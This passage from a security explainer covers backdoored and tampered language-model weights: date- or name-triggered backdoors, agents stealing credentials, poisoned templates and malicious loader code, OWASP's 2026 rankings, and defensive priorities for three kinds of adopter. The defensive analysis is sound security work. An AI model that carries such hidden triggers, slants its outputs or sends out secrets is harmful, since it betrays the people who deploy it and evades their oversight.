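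The same lack of reports would also be expected if no models were backdoored, so it can't support a claim that backdoored models are common. It is also stronger evidence against some backdoors than others. An agent that sends out passwords leaves traces on the network, just as ordinary malware does, and attackers make mistakes. Pluto Security found the first fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. A backdoor that has never been triggered, or one that slightly favors a supplier, leaves no such traces.

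Tampered weights can do more harm in an agent, because a backdoored model with access to tools can steal the same credentials as malware. A poisoned template can also make an agent do this, as can malicious code on the machine that runs it. The growing use of agents is therefore a better argument for restricting their permissions than for scanning weights in particular. Weight tampering does have one advantage for the attacker, which is that a backdoor in the weights still works when an adopter blocks the two easier methods by refusing to run the publisher's code and replacing the template.

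A patient attacker, such as an intelligence service, gains most from concealment. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* describes a manipulated model as giving the attacker "a persistent change in the system". Hugging Face disabled the fake models from the ARTEX campaign on the day they appeared, whereas a model with a backdoor triggered by a date or a project name could stay in use for months. Even if someone found the backdoor, the weights alone would not prove that the publisher planted it.

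Some attackers are patient. The unidentified person behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent more than two years earning the project's trust. But that attacker chose code, which does exactly what its author wrote. Backdoors in weights are less dependable, partly because an adopter's own training can weaken them. The argument that attackers would choose weights because backdoors are easier to hide there is most convincing for an attacker inside a major developer, or with power over one, because they could test the backdoor thoroughly and would not have to attract users.

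### OWASP's ranking and government guidance

OWASP ranks supply chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, is first. Supply chain risks and poisoning each fell one place from 2025. ReversingLabs attributes this to excessive agency, which means giving models more power to act than they need, rising from sixth to third.

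Neither rank measures weight tampering alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says that the supply chain category includes misplaced trust in downloaded files and that the poisoning category now covers subverted fine-tuning, so a tampered checkpoint could belong in either. OWASP also compared an expert vote with incident data. According to Invicti, the two fully agreed on only one entry, the disclosure of sensitive information, so the ranks of both categories are partly a matter of judgment.

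Excess privileges and unclear accountability, which CISA warns about in its guidance on agents, can cause harm whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

### Priorities for three adopters

For a hobbyist who chats with a model at home, the greatest danger is malicious programs that come with the model. The first precaution is to download from the developer or an established converter, even if another upload is trending. The hobbyist should also leave trust_remote_code off and not run scripts or commands just because they appear on the model's page or in its output.

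Keeping the software up to date comes next. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that a malicious configuration file could run code even with trust_remote_code off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). ThreatRoundup also recommends PyTorch 2.6 or later, whose default settings block the malicious pickle files that JFrog found. If a hobbyist's model has no tools and they check important answers elsewhere, searching for a weight backdoor is not worth their time.

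A company running a coding agent should first limit the agent's tools, network access and credentials, since doing so reduces the damage from malicious code, templates and weights alike. ThreatRoundup advises letting the servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, because the ARTEX program sent stolen data to a repository there.

The company should then find out who can overwrite the models in its registry. It should use the developer's weights and template if they are good enough for the job. If it needs someone else's fine-tune, it should compare the weights with those of the base model and record the agent's tool calls in tests that include future dates and the names of the company's products. A backdoor scanner is worth running after that, but the company should not relax the limits if the scanner finds nothing.

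A government body is more likely to be targeted by a patient attacker, possibly one inside the developer, and hashes and signatures don't protect against such an attacker. The body should ask the developer for training records, keep its own copy of the original weights, and do its own fine-tuning and quantization. Its testers should try the names of its programs, officials and allies as triggers, because an attacker targeting it would want a trigger that appears in its work.

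Cutting the system off from the internet would stop a backdoor from sending secrets out, but not from slanting a summary or leaving out a warning. Before a serious decision, staff should read the underlying documents and ask a model from an unrelated developer the same question. If the answers differ, the cause may be an ordinary error, but staff should find out which answer is right before they act.
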